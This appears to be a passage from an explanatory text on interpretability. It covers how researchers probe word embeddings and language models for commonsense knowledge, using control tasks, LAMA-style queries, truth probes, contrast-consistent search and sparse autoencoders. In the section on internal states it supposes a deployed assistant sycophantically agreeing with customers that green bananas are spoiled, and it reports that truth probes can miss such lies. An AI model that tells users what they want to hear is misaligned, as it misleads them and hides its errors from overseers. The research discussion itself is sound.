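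Scores for the properties "black" and "made of wood" were higher than expected, and Sommerauer and Fokkens suspected that their data was the reason. Many of the black things were animals, and many of the things not made of wood were animals or food, so a probe could score well on either property by recognising animals. For danger, they could check this with a smaller set of examples judged by crowd workers, which had a better mix of categories. The linear probe still scored 0.86, and it classified a rhinoceros as dangerous but not a giraffe or a zebra.

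Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found a similar pattern in geography. Probes on ordinary word vectors accounted for 50% to 59% of the variation in latitude and longitude among places around the world, but they ordered places within a single country poorly. The names of Italian towns appear among Italian words, which is enough to locate a town in Italy but not to distinguish Milan's location from Naples's.

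### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang studied this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word in a sentence as one of 45 types, such as noun or verb. The vectors came from ELMo, a language model that computes a new vector for a word in each sentence where it appears.

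For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed. "Banana" might count as a past-tense verb wherever it appeared. These labels follow no rule, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
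|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score about equally well on the real task, but the large network learned the meaningless labels almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's vectors represent parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to "craftspeople", whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

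The choice of probe can affect which vectors seem better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have been more accurate only because its vectors make it easier to identify the word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets a single label in the control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe ranked worst of those tested on selectivity but best on another test. Despite such criticism, control tasks remain a standard baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as one.

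It doesn't transfer directly to the banana test, however, because memorising helps only if the same words appear in training and testing. Sommerauer and Fokkens tested each word on a probe that hadn't been trained on it, so a memorised label for "lemon" doesn't help with "banana". To find out how high a probe can score on such a test when there is no real pattern to find, a researcher has to scramble the properties themselves.

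### When meaningless properties score well

In August 2025, Herasimchyk and colleagues trained models to predict the properties of concepts from the input embeddings of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. These embeddings are the fixed vectors that BERT looks up for each token before it processes the sentence, so they resemble ordinary word embeddings. The models were trained to predict all the properties in three sets of norms, which are collections of properties that people have listed or rated for each concept.

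The McRae norms cover 541 nouns and 2,526 properties. For each noun, the team compared the model's ten highest-ranked properties with the properties people had listed. They then changed the model's input or what it had to predict.

| Input | Properties to predict | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT embeddings | Real properties | 0.25 |
| The norms themselves | Real properties | 0.27 |
| BERT embeddings | Real properties, but random categories | 0.23 |
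| BERT embeddings | Shuffled properties | 0.10 |
| BERT embeddings | A random number for every property | 0.01 |

Even when the model received the answers as its input, it scored only 0.27, hardly better than the 0.25 it scored with BERT. The main cause is that 67% of the McRae properties belong to only one noun. If that noun is in the test set, the training data contains no example of the property. An embedding that encoded every property of bananas would therefore also get a low score, so the engineer couldn't tell from the 0.25 how much knowledge BERT's vectors contain.

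In the shuffled version, each noun kept its number of properties but received them at random. The score of 0.10 on this version means that part of the original 0.25 may not reflect meaning. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the 0.10 to the data being a huge table in which almost every cell is zero.

To get the 0.23, they replaced only each noun's categories. A raven, for example, was no longer listed as a bird, an animal and a scavenger, and might be listed instead as a fruit, a musical instrument and a building. They had expected a large drop, because categories are central to what people know about things. But the average noun in these norms has about 13 properties, and the raven kept all its other properties, so this result is weaker evidence than it first appears.

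In the Binder norms, people rated how strongly words relate to features such as taste and sound, on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the feature's name. "Banana" has six letters and "taste" has five, so banana's rating for taste became 1. The model predicted these length differences almost as well as the real ratings, with rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.74 respectively. The researchers think this happened because so many of the length differences are tied, which makes rank correlation a poor measure here.

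Even a perfect score on such ratings wouldn't be enough to answer the engineer's question. *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (2018) points out that these ratings record how important an attribute is to a concept, but not necessarily its value. For example, they could record that colour matters for bananas without recording that bananas are yellow.

Real and random norms did differ on another measure. The team took the properties that the model predicted for a noun, found the ten nouns with the most similar properties, and checked how many were also among its ten nearest neighbours in the human norms. On McRae, the share was 0.37 for the real norms and 0.19 for both the shuffled and the fully random ones. On Binder, it was 0.56 against 0.19. So BERT's input embeddings do contain information about which things are alike, though this method can't establish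 which properties make them alike. The measure isn't fully reliable, since letter counts on the McRae norms scored 0.33 against 0.36 for the real properties when the team used a small neural network for the predictions.

In a follow-up, *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) conclude that predicting properties from embeddings fails as a way to explain the embeddings. They also write that shuffled properties scored nearly as well as real ones, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures of 0.10 and 0.25. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) is more favourable to input embeddings. It sorted them into clusters and found that these reflected a wider range of semantic attributes than grammar or word form could plausibly explain. The paper notes that a cluster may be sensitive to something that only correlates with the attribute. The two findings are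 compatible, because vectors can group bananas with lemons without containing a separate, readable entry for yellow.

### Embeddings built to be read

Another approach is to rebuild the embedding so that its dimensions mean something to people. People describe a thing by mentioning a few characteristic properties, not by listing everything it lacks. Subramanian and colleagues designed SPINE to imitate this by converting each 300-number vector into 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, most of them at or near 0.

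The conversion uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a middle layer. SPINE's middle layer has 1,000 units, and their values become the new vector. Training minimises three things together: the error in reproducing the original vector, the amount by which a unit's average activity exceeds a set limit, and a penalty that pushes each unit's value towards 0 or 1. For a unit with value z, that penalty is z(1 − z), which is 0 when z is 0 or 1 and largest when z is 0.5.

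The team used a word-intrusion test to measure whether people could interpret the result. They took the four words with the highest values in a dimension, added an intruder that scored low there but high in some other dimension, and asked three people to pick the odd one out. This is easy if the dimension has a clear theme. Someone who sees "banana, lemon, mango, carburettor, peach" will pick the carburettor. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

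| Embedding | Intruder found, original | Intruder found, SPINE | Word similarity, original | Word similarity, SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0% | 68.4% | 66.8 | 64.8 |
| word2vec | 26.1% | 74.8% | 68.4 | 62.8 |

People did little better than chance on the original dimensions and far better on SPINE's. The two columns on the right measure how well the cosines match human judgements of similarity (as a rank correlation multiplied by 100). However, SPINE lowered word2vec's score on this measure by more than five points.

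On six other tasks, such as classifying questions and news articles, the SPINE version of GloVe performed better than the original on all six, and the SPINE version of word2vec performed better on three and worse on three. So readability doesn't always reduce accuracy. But with 2,000 or more dimensions, the themes became even clearer while performance on the other tasks fell severely. In the extreme case, where every word had its own dimension, anyone could read the embedding, but the cosine of "banana" and "lemon" would be 0, the same as that of "banana" and "carburettor".

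Later papers used the same test on other embedding methods. *Word Equations* (2020) labels each dimension with a word, and people found the intruder more often when they could see the label. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls word intrusion the de facto test of interpretability, and its method performed about as well as SPINE on that test.

A readable embedding would help the engineer trace an answer. If the assistant's classifier takes SPINE vectors as input, it uses the active dimensions for "banana", so an explanation that names those dimensions is more likely to be faithful than one added afterwards. But the word-intrusion test checks only whether the words in a dimension belong together. A dimension whose top words are "banana", "lemon", "peel" and "yellow" would pass easily, but the engineer would still have to know for herself that yellow is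 the colour and peel is the part people throw away.

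## Finding out what a language model knows by asking it

If the grocer's assistant runs on a language model, the engineer can ask it what colour bananas are. But a single answer is weak evidence of what the model contains, because rewording the question slightly may change the answer. So researchers ask about the same fact in many ways and compare the answers.

### A test for one fact

The engineer picks a fact, that ripe bananas are yellow, and writes questions about it in several formats, with several wordings for each format. For each question she records the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. She averages this over the wordings and corrects it for guessing:

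score = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the average probability and c is the chance level, which is 0.25 with four options, 0.5 with two, and practically 0 when the model can answer with any word. A score of 0 means the model does no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the engineer counts a score of 0.6 or more as a pass.

| Format | Example | p | c | Score | Result |
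|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | A ripe banana is ... | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | Fail |
| Open question | What colour is a ripe banana? | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 | Pass |
| Multiple choice | Is a ripe banana yellow, purple, blue or pink? | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.80 | Pass |
| Negated choice | Which is not the colour of a ripe banana, yellow or purple? | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Fail |
| True or false | Ripe bananas are yellow. Ripe bananas are purple. | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Fail |
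| Misleading hint | Purple? What colour is a ripe banana? | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | Fail |

The true-or-false row averages a true and a false statement, because a model that answered "true" to everything would otherwise get full marks.

The failure on completion is probably harmless. "A ripe banana is" can also continue with "sweet" or "soft", which take up some of the probability. If the model gives the eleven basic colour words a total probability of 0.44, then yellow's share is 0.40/0.44, or 0.91, which passes easily. The failure on the negated question is more serious, since a model that could use the fact would reject yellow there.

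Chance can also be too low a baseline. Li and colleagues found that Gopher scored well above it on PIQA even with the questions hidden. They also found that the prompt's format and the scoring formula, which have little to do with common sense, could change results by up to 19%.

### Language models as knowledge bases

These tests grew out of the idea that a language model might replace a knowledge base. Filling a knowledge base from text takes a chain of programs whose errors accumulate. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, proposed asking the model directly. Their test, LAMA, turns each fact into a sentence with a blank and checks which of about 21,000 words the model ranks first for the blank.

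The commonsense test used 11,458 facts from ConceptNet, with a word hidden in the sentences that volunteers had typed. The largest BERT model filled the blank correctly 19.2% of the time, while always guessing the most frequent answers for each relation would have scored at most 4.8%. On facts from Wikidata, an encyclopaedic knowledge base, BERT scored 32.3%. A knowledge base that an extraction program had built from sentences stating those facts scored 33.8%, even with generous help in matching names.

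The ConceptNet score understates BERT's knowledge. For "A pond is for", the expected answer was "fish", but BERT ranked "swimming", "fishing" and "bathing" higher. Petroni and colleagues also noted that another wording might get a better result, so their scores are a lower bound on what a model knows. They considered this fair because querying a knowledge base also depends on wording. If it calls a relation "works-for", a query for "is-working-for" finds nothing. *BEAR* (2024) adds that LAMA can only test single-token answers and relies on models trained to fill in blanks.

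Soon afterwards, Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into LAMA's sentences. BERT gave "fly" a probability of about 0.61 as the completion of "Birds can" and about 0.74 as the completion of "Birds cannot". For 31.3% of the ConceptNet sentences, its first choice was the same with and without the negation, although the right answers should differ.

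They also put a misleading word before the sentence. After "Talk? Birds can", BERT's first choice changed from "fly" to "talk". They tried this on 146 ConceptNet questions that BERT had answered correctly. BERT got 82.9% wrong when the added word was a wrong answer it had ranked highly, and 52.1% wrong when the word was chosen at random. Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT was mostly matching the sentence to similar ones in its training text. But BERT could learn negation when trained on sentences labelled true or false, and it then correctly classified every new sentence in an artificial test set.

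Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested models on pairs of closely related questions and found a similar weakness. The models often gave the same answer to both questions, even when the small difference between them should have reversed it.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether models gave the same answer when only the wording changed. They wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, with different wordings of the same relation, such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". They measured consistency as the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. If a model answers "yellow" to four of five wordings and "green" to the fifth, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so its consistency is 60%.

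The largest BERT model's consistency was 61.1%. It answered 48.1% of the questions correctly in one standard wording, but only 29.5% in every wording. Consistency is of little use without accuracy, since a rule that always gave the most common answer for a relation was perfectly consistent but right only 23.1% of the time. Elazar and colleagues applied the measure only to relations with one right answer, which excludes questions with several, such as "What colour are bananas?"

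Newer models are better at this, though not uniformly. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compared versions of one model trained on between one million and about 30 billion tokens, and accuracy and consistency rose with the amount of training text. But even the best models that Kelly and colleagues tested in 2026 scored noticeably lower when they had to get every repeat and variant of a question right.

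*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) gives some evidence on negation from OLMo 3, a 2025 model whose developers also released copies saved during training. The version with 7 billion parameters needed 99,000 training steps before it could answer ordinary multiple-choice questions about at least a quarter of the test facts, and 868,000 steps when the questions asked which option was not correct. In the finished model, differences between wordings still accounted for 39% of the variation in the log probability of the right answer. This is a small model by 2026 standards, and the most capable ones may do better.

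### Green bananas in books

A model can also fail because its training text is misleading. People rarely mention what everyone takes for granted, so text overrepresents the unusual. This is called reporting bias, which Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme measured in 2013 by counting phrases. *The World of an Octopus* found that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books.

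To compare text with what people see, that paper uses crowd workers' estimates of how often 521 common objects come in each of eleven colours. For objects with one typical colour, the colour word that most often came before the object's name in the books was correct in only 43.9% of cases. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was correct in 42.9%, even with the best of several wordings for each object.

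Larger models broke this pattern. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, first confirmed the problem in RoBERTa, which ranked green as the most likely colour for "most bananas". They then tested two families of much larger models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on the same objects, giving each model five worked examples. On objects with one typical colour, the largest GPT-3 scored 82.3% and the largest PaLM 80.8%, while the smallest GPT-3 scored only 19.7%. Of ten PaLM errors, only one was clearly wrong, the answer that picnic baskets are red.

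The larger PaLM models also agreed more with people and slightly less with the phrase counts, which suggests that the models did more than copy the most common word pairs. But Liu and colleagues did not have the models' training text, and the models may have picked up the colours from longer passages that the phrase counts missed. Or the models may have learned what "most" implies, since writers who mention an unusual colour seldom claim that most bananas have it.

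So reporting bias in text doesn't necessarily produce biased answers, at least for colour. Training on images may also help. *The World of an Octopus* found that models trained on both pictures and text were less affected by the bias, though not immune, and many current models train on both. These findings don't show how newer models handle other facts that people seldom write down, such as that bread is not a drink. The engineer can check for the bias by asking about "bananas" and "most bananas" separately and watching for answers that describe the exception instead of the rule.

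### One fact in six formats

In the banana table, a model passed in some formats and failed in others. Elhelo and colleagues tested how common this is and whether a model stores a fact separately for each format. They used five kinds of facts: a country's capital, its official language, the country where a landmark stands, the city where a company is headquartered, and the instrument a musician plays. They asked about each fact in six formats (completion, filling a blank, open question, multiple choice, negated multiple choice, and true or false), with ten wordings per format.

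They followed 230 facts through 105 saved copies, or checkpoints, of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. A fact counted as known in a format once its score, corrected for chance, passed 0.6. The model counted as competent in a format once it knew at least a quarter of the facts that way. If all the formats drew on one shared store, a fact known in any of them should appear in every other format in which the model was competent. In symbols,

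E(f, t) ≤ max( E(f, other formats), E(t) )

where E(f, t) is the checkpoint at which fact f first appears in format t, E(f, other formats) is the first at which it appears in any other format, and E(t) is the first at which the model is competent in t. Suppose the model can answer an open question about France's capital at checkpoint 20 and becomes competent at multiple choice at checkpoint 30. It should then be able to pick Paris from a list by checkpoint 30.

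The 230 facts and six formats make 1,380 combinations. The team excluded 174 because the fact had first appeared in the format under test, and another 175 that were failures because the model had since lost either the fact or its competence in the format. In 47.9% of the remaining 1,031, the fact appeared later than it should have or never appeared. For a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, the figure was 50.3%, though it fell to 33.5% when the team raised the pass mark to 0.8.

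Some of these failures may be due to difficulty rather than separate storage. A model can pick Paris from a list by ruling out the other cities, which takes less knowledge than producing the name. Consistent with this explanation, and leaving aside true-or-false questions, where most facts carried over, facts that the model knew in a format that only required choosing carried over to other formats 3% to 42% of the time. For facts that it could produce itself, the range was 40% to 90%. A model also counted as competent in a format if it could answer for a quarter of the facts, which may not be enough to show that it had mastered the format.

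To test the difficulty explanation, Elhelo and colleagues split the log probability of each right answer into parts:

log p = average + fact + format + combination + wording

If the fact and the format each affected difficulty only separately, the "combination" part should be zero. It was above zero at every checkpoint and accounted for 23% of the variation in the finished model. How well the model knew a fact therefore depended partly on the pairing of fact and format.

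### Searching for the parameters

Elhelo and colleagues then looked inside four finished models, with between 7 and 27 billion parameters, from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. These networks contain attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and neurons, which process it at each token. For each fact in each format, a program searched for a small set of heads and neurons that met three conditions:

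- **Necessary:** switching the set off reduces the right answer to chance.
- **Sufficient:** if the question has "xx" in place of "France", copying in the set's activations from the original question brings back "Paris".
- **Specific:** neither step affects other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.

The search started with every component as a candidate and adjusted its selection over 2,500 steps, with a penalty for each component it kept. The team then tested the selected sets on wordings that the search had not used.

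The searches found such sets in all four models. For official languages in the smallest model, switching off a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on everything else changed by 8% at most. Copying in the activations restored between 69% and 102% of the accuracy lost when the country's name was missing. The sets for one fact in two different formats shared only about 5% of their neurons, even when the search allowed them to overlap, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers.

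The results don't fit a model that has a single store of facts and separate machinery for reading it out in each format. Switching off that machinery should damage every fact in the format, and switching off a stored fact should damage it however the model is asked, but neither happened. However, the search was designed to find separate sets of parameters, so finding them proves that they exist but not that each one holds the whole fact. Elhelo and colleagues accept that other parameters may contribute. They also found less separation for formats that only require choosing an answer, and in the largest model, copying in a set for filling blanks recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions about official languages.

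Models seem to draw on several of these sets when they reason in writing before answering. On questions about landmarks, switching off the set for the format in use cut one Gemma model's accuracy by 20% to 72% when it answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the most damaging set from another format cut accuracy by at most 8% when the model answered directly and by 11% to 31% when it reasoned first. An engineer who lets the model reason may therefore get the right answer even when a direct question fails.

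A language model's answers can depend on the format of the question, which weakens the comparison with a knowledge base. In ConceptNet, every query about the colour of bananas leads to the same few entries, so an engineer who has found them knows what any later query will return. Cyc can give different answers in different microtheories, but people wrote and named those contexts. A language model's correct answer to an open question is only partial evidence of how it will judge a true-or-false statement about the same fact, so the engineer has to test the fact in the formats her customers will use.

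This study tested only encyclopaedic facts, and its parameter search used only facts that the models already knew well. Each fact had one right answer, whereas "bananas are yellow" is a default with exceptions that people seldom state. The same method could test such defaults, but the results for capitals and landmarks may not carry over.

### Comparing a model's answers with ConceptNet

The engineer needs a way to find patterns in the mistakes when there are thousands of answers to check. *CommonsenseVIS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that finds these patterns using ConceptNet as a reference. It works on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, whose writers based the questions on ConceptNet triples.

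For each question, the program finds the words that appear in ConceptNet and looks for paths of up to two triples that link them to the right answer. It then uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to the model's choice, and compares the influential words with those on the ConceptNet paths. Charts group the results by relation and topic, so users can see where the model often fails or doesn't use relevant words. Users can also edit a question and run it again.

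One user found a question about a man who wants air conditioning while he watches the game on Saturday. The right answer was "house", but the model chose "movie theatre", and SHAP gave little weight to "watches the game". The user changed the question so that the man watched television or a live show, and the model still chose "movie theatre". The user concluded that the model was linking "watch" to films and ignoring the rest of the question.

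Ten language processing researchers and practitioners each spent about an hour with the program, including a tutorial. They examined a model that answered 71% of the 1,221 questions correctly. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the program 4.6 for helping them understand the model's performance and 4.4 for helping them infer its unstated reasoning, and they rated their confidence in their own findings 4.4. They also noticed faulty questions, including one that accepted "ocean" but not "sea" as the place seaweed comes from.

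These ratings measure what users thought of the program, not whether their conclusions were right. Nobody checked the conclusions against the model's internal workings, and no comparison group used another tool. One participant pointed out that a path through ConceptNet might not be the reasoning a question requires. It is even less certain to be the reasoning the model used. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the path may be a plausible explanation without being a faithful one.

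ConceptNet also limits which gaps the program can reveal. An outside expert judged that ConceptNet covered the knowledge needed for 91 of 100 sampled questions, but those questions came from ConceptNet. It contains less about when things happen or what follows from an event. If green bananas appear in neither ConceptNet nor the questions, the charts will not show that the model treats them as spoiled.

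### What asking leaves out

Each question gets one answer, so even a narrow topic takes many questions. The engineer needs 5,731 questions to ask whether each of the 521 objects in the colour study can have each of the eleven colours. If she words each question ten ways, she needs 57,310, and she would need more to cover other properties such as taste, price and shelf life.

Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, tried to reduce the number of questions put to a model by predicting its answers. They asked models about a sample of encyclopaedic facts and trained a small program to predict, from an embedding of each fact, whether the model would judge it correctly. On one collection of facts, the best predictor was right about GPT-4o mini 91% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common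 outcome. On another, the best predictor for the larger GPT-4o was right only 60% of the time, against a baseline of 51%.

Such a predictor saves time, but someone still has to supply the facts to check. A program can compile a list of a model's answers to many questions, but the list depends on the questions and how they are worded. Unlike ConceptNet's file, a language model has no entries for the engineer to read through. She learned about the green banana mistake because customers complained, and a similar mistake about plums could stay hidden until somebody asks about plums.

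## Reading knowledge from a model's internal states

A language model can give a wrong answer even when its activations, the numbers it computes from its parameters for a particular input, contain the information needed for the right one. Suppose the grocer's assistant learned from its training text that green bananas are unripe, and the developers then trained it further on chats that customers had rated. If many customers thought green bananas had spoiled, the assistant may have learned to agree with them. The engineer would then get the wrong answer however she phrased the question, but she might still find the right one in the activations.

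The network computes activations in layers, each using the results of the one before. In every layer, each token has its own list of activations, often several thousand numbers long. As with ELMo's vectors, the numbers for "banana" depend on the sentence around it.

### Truth probes

To build a truth probe, a researcher runs a model on statements that she has labelled true or false and saves the activations at the last token of each. She then looks for a direction along which the true statements score higher. A simple way to find one is to subtract the average of the false statements from the average of the true ones. Here is an invented example with two numbers per statement:

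Bananas are yellow: (4, 2). Limes are green: (2, 4).

Bananas are purple: (2, 0). Limes are red: (0, 2).

The averages are (3, 3) and (1, 1), so the direction is (2, 2). Multiplying each activation by this direction gives 12 for both true statements and 4 for both false ones. If "strawberries are red" lies at (3, 2), it scores 10, which is above the midpoint of 8, so the probe classifies it as true.

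Researchers usually grade such probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A value near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but scores the false ones higher.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether a probe could score well by itself. They replaced the parameters of the language model Llama-3.1-8B with random values and trained four types of probe on statements about animals. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58. With the original parameters it was 1.0 for all four types, so the probes were picking up something the model had learned.

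### Finding the direction without labels

Labels come from people, who can be wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore tried to find the direction from logic alone. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts by turning each question into two texts:

x⁺: Are ripe bananas yellow? Yes

x⁻: Are ripe bananas yellow? No

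The program saves the activations for both. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then turns each activation into a probability p that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise, on average over the questions,

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

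The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for everything, which the second term penalises. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Burns and colleagues compared the probe with asking the models directly, on ten sets of questions that included PIQA. Averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time and the models' own answers 67.2%. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones to induce more mistakes. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA was 82.1% before and 83.8% after, which suggests that the misleading text changed the model's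 answers but left the information in its internal states intact.

The weakness is that many properties besides truth also take opposite values on x⁺ and x⁻. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give 1 to x⁺ and 0 to x⁻ when the question mentions fruit, and the reverse when it doesn't. Its answers would be perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss would be zero.

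Farquhar and colleagues tested whether such a probe turns up in practice. They asked a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised methods had done well on the plain prompts, but now classified the reviews no better than chance. Two of them had learned to tell Banana from Shed, and so had many runs of contrast-consistent search. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what someone called Alice thought of the film, and the probes learned to detect Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may not be knowledge.

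### Negations, new tasks and new wordings

A probe trained on labeled statements avoids that problem only in part, because its true and false statements may also differ in ways other than truth. The usual check is to train the probe on one kind of statement and test it on another. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 (chance level) as a pass. The probes passed on no topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B, and all six with the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

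They also used a probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. The model answered 55.3% of the questions correctly. Of the 80% of answers that the probe judged true, 64.1% were correct. By these figures, about a fifth of the answers that the probe rejected were also correct.

The result on negation depends on the layer probed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. One would expect this from a probe that detected the association between Paris and France but ignored the "not". From the middle layers onward, probes trained the same way worked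 on both kinds of statement.

Poulis and colleagues found two further limits. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. Probes also stopped working when the model had to keep count. A probe trained on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by two cities, scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so missing information doesn't explain the lower score. All four models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

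*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports something similar for probes that judge a model's own answers. The directions for different tasks were at right angles, and a probe trained on one task generally failed on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more encouraging results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, where probes carried over well among five kinds of truth. But they failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear, as the engineer suspects her assistant does. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a shared direction exists even though narrower training misses it.

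Rewording a statement can make a probe fail. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an "honesty direction" in five types of model, found with questions from a test of common misconceptions. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases, even when the paraphrase only replaced some words. A probe that classifies "green bananas are unripe" as true may therefore be unreliable on "a banana that is still green isn't ready to eat", so the engineer has to test it on many wordings, just as she tested the model's answers.

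### Sparse autoencoders

A truth probe can only judge statements that somebody thinks of. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find out what is in the activations without deciding in advance what to look for. They apply to language models the idea behind SPINE, the readable word embedding from 2017. A program takes an activation h and computes a much longer list of numbers f, called features, from which it then tries to rebuild h:

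f = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = V f + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part is the rebuilding error, as in SPINE. The second penalises active features, with a strength set by λ, so that only a few are above zero for any token. This is meant to make each feature stand for one thing. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to its model Claude 3 Sonnet, using up to 34 million features. One feature was active on pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and on mentions of it in several languages. When researchers held this feature at a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

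The features come without names. To label one, a person or another language model reads the passages where it is most active and writes down what they have in common, such as "ripe fruit". A second model can test the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

Good labels are weaker evidence of learned knowledge than they seem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random parameters, and the features scored about as well on automatic labelling as those from trained networks. A random network preserves some of the patterns already in text. Truth probes did much better on this control, since their scores fell almost to chance when the network was random.

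Several tests in 2025 compared the features with simple probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues used 113 classification tasks, concentrating on conditions where features should help, such as very few examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Features did better on some tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests and found that a linear probe on the raw activations worked better on new kinds of request than probes on features. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *AxBench*, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues also found that subtracting averages, as in the banana example, detected concepts better than features did.

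All three tests started from a property the researchers could name. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued later that year that sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to such tests and are better for finding concepts nobody has thought to look for. The engineer could use a probe to check her suspicion about green bananas. To learn what else the assistant associates with spoiled food, she could list the features active on text about it, which might give her ideas to test.

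A feature usually stands for a concept rather than a fact. If the features for "banana" and "yellow" are active together, that doesn't show how the two are related, just as closeness in a word embedding doesn't.

### Models that put activations into words

Researchers can also have a language model write descriptions of activations. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, did this without training. They ran Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on a text and saved one activation. Then they gave the same model a prompt to summarise a message, with a placeholder where the message should be, and replaced the placeholder's activation in an early layer with the saved one. The model summarised the saved activation as if it were text.

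A language model that has written "banana" will easily go on to write "yellow", whatever the activation contained. Chen and colleagues therefore scored each word of the description:

score = P(word | earlier words, activation inserted) − P(word | earlier words, no activation)

Suppose the description is "a banana is yellow". If "banana" has a probability of 0.70 with the activation and 0.01 without it, its score is 0.69, and the word very likely came from the activation. If "yellow" has 0.32 and 0.30, its score is only 0.02, and the model probably supplied the word itself. (These figures are invented.)

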